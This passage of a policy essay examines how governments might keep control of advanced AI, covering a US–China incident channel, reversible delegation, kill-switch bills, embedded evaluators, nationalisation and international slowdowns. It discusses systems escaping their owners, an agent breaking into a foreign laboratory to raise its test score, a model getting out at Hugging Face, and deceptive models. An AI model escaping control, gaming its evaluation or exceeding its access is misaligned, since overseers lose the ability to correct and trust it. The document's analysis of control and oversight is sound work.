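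The proposal has a deeper problem if the owner has already lost control, because deterrence works on people who can change course. A government whose system has escaped cannot obey a demand to stop, and the threat may not deter the system itself. A foreign attack on the data centre would then be closer to a rescue than a punishment, and the government might even ask for one. But it would first have to admit the loss of control to the rivals most able to exploit it.

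Sabotage and accidents could also look alike. If a training run failed because of a hidden cyberattack, its owner might blame a rival that had done nothing. If an agent broke into a foreign AI laboratory to improve its test score, the break-in could look like the start of a sabotage campaign. The more states prepare for such campaigns, the more readily they will suspect one. Hendrycks and his co-authors have good reasons to think that rivals would be tempted to sabotage a leading project, but weaker reasons to think that this temptation would keep the peace.

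### The US–China dialogue on AI

The United States and China began to build a channel for handling such misunderstandings in autumn 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Later that month, during Xi's summit with Trump, the two governments agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. This wording suggests that China is at least as interested in the benefits of AI as in the dangers.

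In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said they also expected to share good practice on testing models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that they planned to take the talks further in Shenzhen, where Trump was to meet Xi for the third time that year. Bessent warned against illusions about how far the two sides differed.

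The channel is close to what RAND's participants had asked for, and it has a good precedent in the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could set off a nuclear weapon. They kept the agreement through years of hostility because neither wanted to start a war by mistake. But a channel is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

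A warning about AI would also be harder to believe than one about a missile. Suppose an American military AI agent damages a Chinese power station, and Washington tells Beijing that the agent acted against orders. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same, because the claim might prevent a counterattack. The state would still be legally responsible, even if its army's agent had disobeyed. To be believed, Washington might have to hand over the agent's instructions and records, which would show a rival how its military AI works. It also couldn't give even an honest warning until it had noticed that something was wrong.

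## What a state can do to keep the final decision

Most useful measures have to be in place before a government loses control of an AI system. After that, it may have little to offer its neighbours except an honest explanation. A government can take some of these measures alone, such as keeping a few clerks who can calculate pensions without AI. Others need the agreement of companies or rival states.

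| Measure | Main route addressed | Who must cooperate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions, expiry dates, named officials | Delegation | Parliament and ministries | Slower decisions |
| Staff who can work by hand | Delegation and dependence | Ministries | Salaries |
| Several suppliers, spare capacity | Dependence | Ministries and suppliers | Paying for more than one system |
| Revenue and rights that don't rest on labour | Dependence | Parliament and the owners of AI | Higher taxes on owners |
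| Power to halt training or operation | Takeover | Developers and data centres | Lost services, later models |
| Evaluators inside laboratories, incident reports | Takeover | Developers | Staff, exposure of trade secrets |
| Nationalisation | Takeover, dependence on a firm | Parliament and the laboratory's staff | Compensation, concentrated power |
| International slowdown | Takeover | Rival states | Delayed benefits, inspections |

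### Keeping delegation reversible

A law can reserve some decisions for people. Germany's law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Software can calculate a vehicle tax, for example, but cannot decide alone whether a family deserves leniency.

Such a rule achieves little if the official only signs. The official in the earlier example had 90 seconds for each of her 300 cases a day. If she spent 15 minutes on each, she could handle only 30, and the ministry would need ten times as many reviewers. A state can afford this for a few grave decisions, such as taking a child away from its parents. For the rest, a right of appeal to a person is more realistic.

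Parliaments have long put time limits on powers they feared they might not get back. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and Britain's law on military discipline lapses unless Parliament renews it at least every five years. A ministry's authority to let software award road contracts could likewise expire after three years. But a parliament that cannot do without the software will renew the authority whatever it thinks of the results. It would have more of a choice if the ministry first had to award contracts without the software for a week and report what went wrong.

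Albania's Constitutional Court has held that the official with the legal power to act is responsible for what an AI system does. For this to work, the government has to name that official and let her suspend the system without permission from whoever bought it. The government also has to protect her if she suspends the system in good faith and turns out to be wrong, or she will have a strong reason to leave it on.

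Skills are harder to preserve, because they disappear as people retire, without anyone deciding to abolish them. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, partly because officers might have to manage without satellites. A pension office could keep 200 of its 2,000 clerks to work through a random tenth of its cases by hand. At €50,000 each, they would cost €10 million a year. They couldn't take over the whole caseload immediately, but they could train others, and the ministry could use their results to see how often the software was wrong. But the finance ministry would be tempted to cut their jobs in every year without a crisis.

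European law will eventually require some of these protections. Under the EU's AI Act, people must be able to override or stop "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, border control and the courts. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the duties for these uses until 2 December 2027. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where an irreversible mistake could do the most harm.

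### Keeping other ways to do the work

A ministry may have the right to replace a system but have nothing to replace it with. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty and related subjects, Tran (2026) argues that evidence of failure must reach a body with the power to correct it, and that a workable alternative must still exist. A state can easily lose that alternative. For example, a ministry that leaves a cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, rebuild the models it has adapted and retrain its staff. Tran finds that published national indicators are of very little use for judging whether a state could make such a change.

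A ministry could test whether it can change suppliers by giving 80% of its cases to one and 20% to another, then swapping the shares for a week each year. This costs more than a single contract and offers little protection if both suppliers rent the same data centres. The ministry could also require each supplier to leave a copy of its model's weights with a third party, to be released if the supplier failed or refused service. The copy would help only a state with the chips and engineers to run it.

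Spare computing capacity abroad helps a state withstand invasion or sabotage. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important government data in a data centre in Luxembourg that is under Estonian jurisdiction. But spare machines do not help against a bad AI model if they run the same one.

Protecting people's influence is much harder than keeping a second supplier. In fiscal 2025, US individual income and payroll taxes raised about $4.4 trillion. To replace that revenue, a public investment fund that paid out 3% of its value each year would need to hold about $147 trillion. That is about 70 times the roughly $2.1 trillion that Norway's oil fund held at the end of 2025. No government is likely to save that much, so governments would have to tax the owners of AI.

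Whether the money comes from a fund or from those owners, the state would risk becoming like an oil state, because it would need its citizens less. A possible remedy is to pay the money to citizens, so that the government has to ask for part of it back in taxes. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but the governor cut it by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court held the next year that the dividend needs the legislature's approval like other spending. A constitutional guarantee would be stronger, at least while courts could enforce it.

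States can also preserve people's ability to refuse orders. A constitution might require human officers to make arrests and disperse crowds even when machines could do so more cheaply. Like the Soviet plotters in 1991, a president who wanted to crush a protest would then still need thousands of people to cooperate.

### Legal power to stop a model

Among Western governments, the European Union has gone furthest in regulating general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. But keeping a model off the European market does not stop its developer from training or using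 it in California.

The worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests, and it is unclear whether the Act covers them. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Even if the courts accept this reading, the Commission could act only after the developer had failed to contain the model. By mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

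The United States relies more on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the work. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still meet its commitments. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that, according to the text, the commitments could later become law.

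Some American states have passed binding laws. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* lists three that Anthropic supported as transparency bills: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Of the three, the Illinois law focuses most on outside audits. Officials can learn from an audit that a laboratory is breaking its own rules, but an audit requirement alone doesn't let them stop a training run. Congress could also override such laws.

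Several proposals in Congress would give the federal government power to halt the development or use of advanced AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

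None of these was law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. In an executive order, Trump has already ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

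### The capacity to use that power

The European unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They have to judge evidence from companies that employ thousands of people and know their own models far better than the unit does.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for an American agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the aviation authority can ground aircraft. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and kept it out of service for 20 months. Airlines managed because they had other planes. A regulator would find it much harder to stop the only system that could pay a country's pensions, so the power to halt a model depends partly on measures that keep the state from depending on a single system.

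A government also has to know where a dangerous model is running and whom to call. Participants in RAND's exercises thought the US government was poorly equipped to shut machines down, and a new law alone would not change that. US nuclear power plants rehearse their emergency plans with local authorities every two years. AI companies, cloud providers and ministries could do the same, and their rehearsals could include actually shutting down a less important service. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd suggests agreeing in advance on "red lines", kinds of dangerous behaviour that would trigger a planned response. This would help because abilities that seemed alarming two years ago now look normal.

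The US government has begun to plan. Trump has put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose tasks include "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. The force's first report is due about 1 February 2027. Christiano doubts that there is time to prepare if development continues at its present pace. In the lectures he published with Wiblin, he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance needed to slow down more sharply later.

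### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that testing a finished model is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose earlier in development, and that some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses only internally. An embedded evaluator can also check whether the company monitors all its agents.

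Anthropic began giving a team from METR this kind of access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives the terms as TechCrunch reported them. The six researchers have company laptops and office space, and may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model design details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

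Security specialist Jacob Krell objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks they will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but those examiners work for agencies that can order changes or help close a bank, while METR can only publish what it finds.

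OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

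Evaluators who depend on laboratories for income or access also have a reason not to offend them. Bollinger and colleagues regard lasting funding from outside the industry as the single most useful step towards independent monitoring. A government could raise this money through a levy on AI companies and choose the evaluators itself. It could also let them refer serious findings to a regulator with the power to halt a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their results have little influence on decisions about development.

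Incident reports have a similar weakness. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, but on 6 November the Commission had to send OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. In Australia, OpenAI discovered an incident only after 54 days. A duty to report within 48 hours does not help with such a delay, so reporting rules also need to require monitoring.

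In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, since Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants legislation, and in November he proposed principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes these principles as a minimum of five elements. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to set the final terms, though it doesn't make his proposal wrong.

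### Whether nationalisation gives control

A government that does not trust a laboratory could take it over. Its officials would no longer have to ask for records, and could spend an extra six months on testing without worrying about investors. The state could protect the weights with military security. It could also end the domestic race between rival laboratories by merging them.

A state that seized an AI laboratory might gain little more than legal ownership. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies' presidents went on running the mills on the government's behalf until the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful in June. Officials who took over an AI laboratory would probably also have to leave its managers in place, because the officials would not know how to train a model. Engineers could resign and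 take much of the laboratory's understanding with them. The state would then have the weights, but could not reliably tell what was wrong with a model or fix it.

A state can overcome this with long preparation. The US government has owned its nuclear weapons laboratories for decades, while universities and companies run them under contract and federal experts supervise the work. Nationalisation could therefore give a state real control if it already employed enough people who understood the models. The models would also have to be controllable, since a change of owner would not make a deceptive model honest.

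It would also leave the state regulating itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it was too lenient.

The gravest risk of nationalisation is that it could give control of the most capable AI to whoever leads the government. A private laboratory can refuse a government demand, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the US defence department. If the president appointed the head of the laboratory, that obstacle would disappear. A legislature could require a court's consent before anyone used the most capable models on the country's own citizens, and give one team the power to retrain a model and another the power to deploy it. These checks would slow the state's response to an emergency, but without them nationalisation would reduce one danger while increasing the risk that a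 leader misuses AI.

A government could instead take a "golden share", which carries a veto over a few decisions. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025. A similar share in an AI laboratory could let a government block the transfer of weights abroad or the start of a very large training run. The engineers would stay, and the government would have less power to abuse, though its officials would still need to understand the decisions they could veto.

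Most countries have no leading AI laboratory to nationalise. For them, public ownership means building or adapting a model, as Singapore did with SEA-LION. Their engineers would get practice in changing a model, which would probably help the state keep control more than owning the model would. These countries would still rely on foreign chips.

### An international halt or slowdown

No single country can prevent a takeover by a system built elsewhere. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four arrangements for developers. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause. They could also let one auditor test all their models, with every developer stopping if any model fails. Finally, the law could require them to test their models and stop if the models show dangerous abilities. A treaty would have to extend a similar arrangement to governments.

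Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, told Tom Reed in June that an agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could slow development. He wants governments to try both short pauses before dangerous training runs and a longer treaty. The small number makes a deal easier to negotiate, but any of them might lose their position or change their mind. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the case for being able to slow down as quite strong, but expresses doubt about how well it would work in practice, especially between countries.

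80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a more detailed plan, Kokotajlo's, for a verified deal between the United States and China that would ban rapid, automated AI research and delay superintelligence until around 2040. What happened in the data centres that trained the leading models would be public, and several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of AI capability. Each side would hold kill switches for the computing power the other had added since signing, and could use them to destroy it if the deal broke down.

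Inspectors could verify part of this, because the thousands of chips that the largest training runs need are hard to hide. Foreign inspection has a precedent in a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. But counting chips is less useful for detecting better algorithms. Data centres that serve customers would also stay private under Kokotajlo's plan, so inspectors would need some way to confirm that nobody was training a model in one of them.

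If a secret project takes 12 months and inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering it in any month, it has about a 7% chance of going unnoticed (0.8¹²). If automated research cut the project to three months, that chance would rise to 51%. An agreement is therefore easier to verify before AI can do most AI research, which is a good reason to negotiate early.

States sometimes cheat on agreements. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. That treaty had no inspections, so it is weak evidence about how a deal with inspections would work. Kokotajlo's kill switches are supposed to make cheating less attractive, but they would also let a rival cripple a country's data centres during an unrelated crisis, so a state that accepted them would be giving up part of its final decision to avoid losing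 all of it to machines.

A slowdown would also delay new medicines and other benefits. Irving thinks the economy could keep growing for years as people learned to use existing models better, though he admits there is a trade-off. Critics add that chips could accumulate during a pause, and progress could then jump when the pause ended. This risk is smaller if the agreement limits chips as well as training.

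### The fear of falling behind

Many governments would rather not slow AI development. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. If only careful states obey strict limits, the others could build the most capable systems and set the terms for everyone else.

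The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies in democracies to coordinate first, with government support. In the meantime, he wants tighter chip controls and better protection against theft to keep China from overtaking them. He thinks even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expects coordination with authoritarian governments to be much harder.

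This answer works only while the leading country is ahead, and nobcan measure a lead exactly. A country that is 18 months ahead can slow down for six months and stay ahead, but if a rival steals its model weights, it loses the lead at once. For a state with no lead, the better answer is the earlier one, that a system it cannot control may not make it stronger. But a government might accept a small risk of losing control to avoid domination by a rival.

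Washington has not always treated its lead over China as its first concern. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. If the government was willing to consider those sales, it could presumably also consider an extra month of testing.

Most measures that keep a state from irreversibly delegating to AI or depending on it would not slow AI development. For example, a country that keeps 200 pension clerks and a second supplier can switch off a bad model sooner, without delaying its next one.
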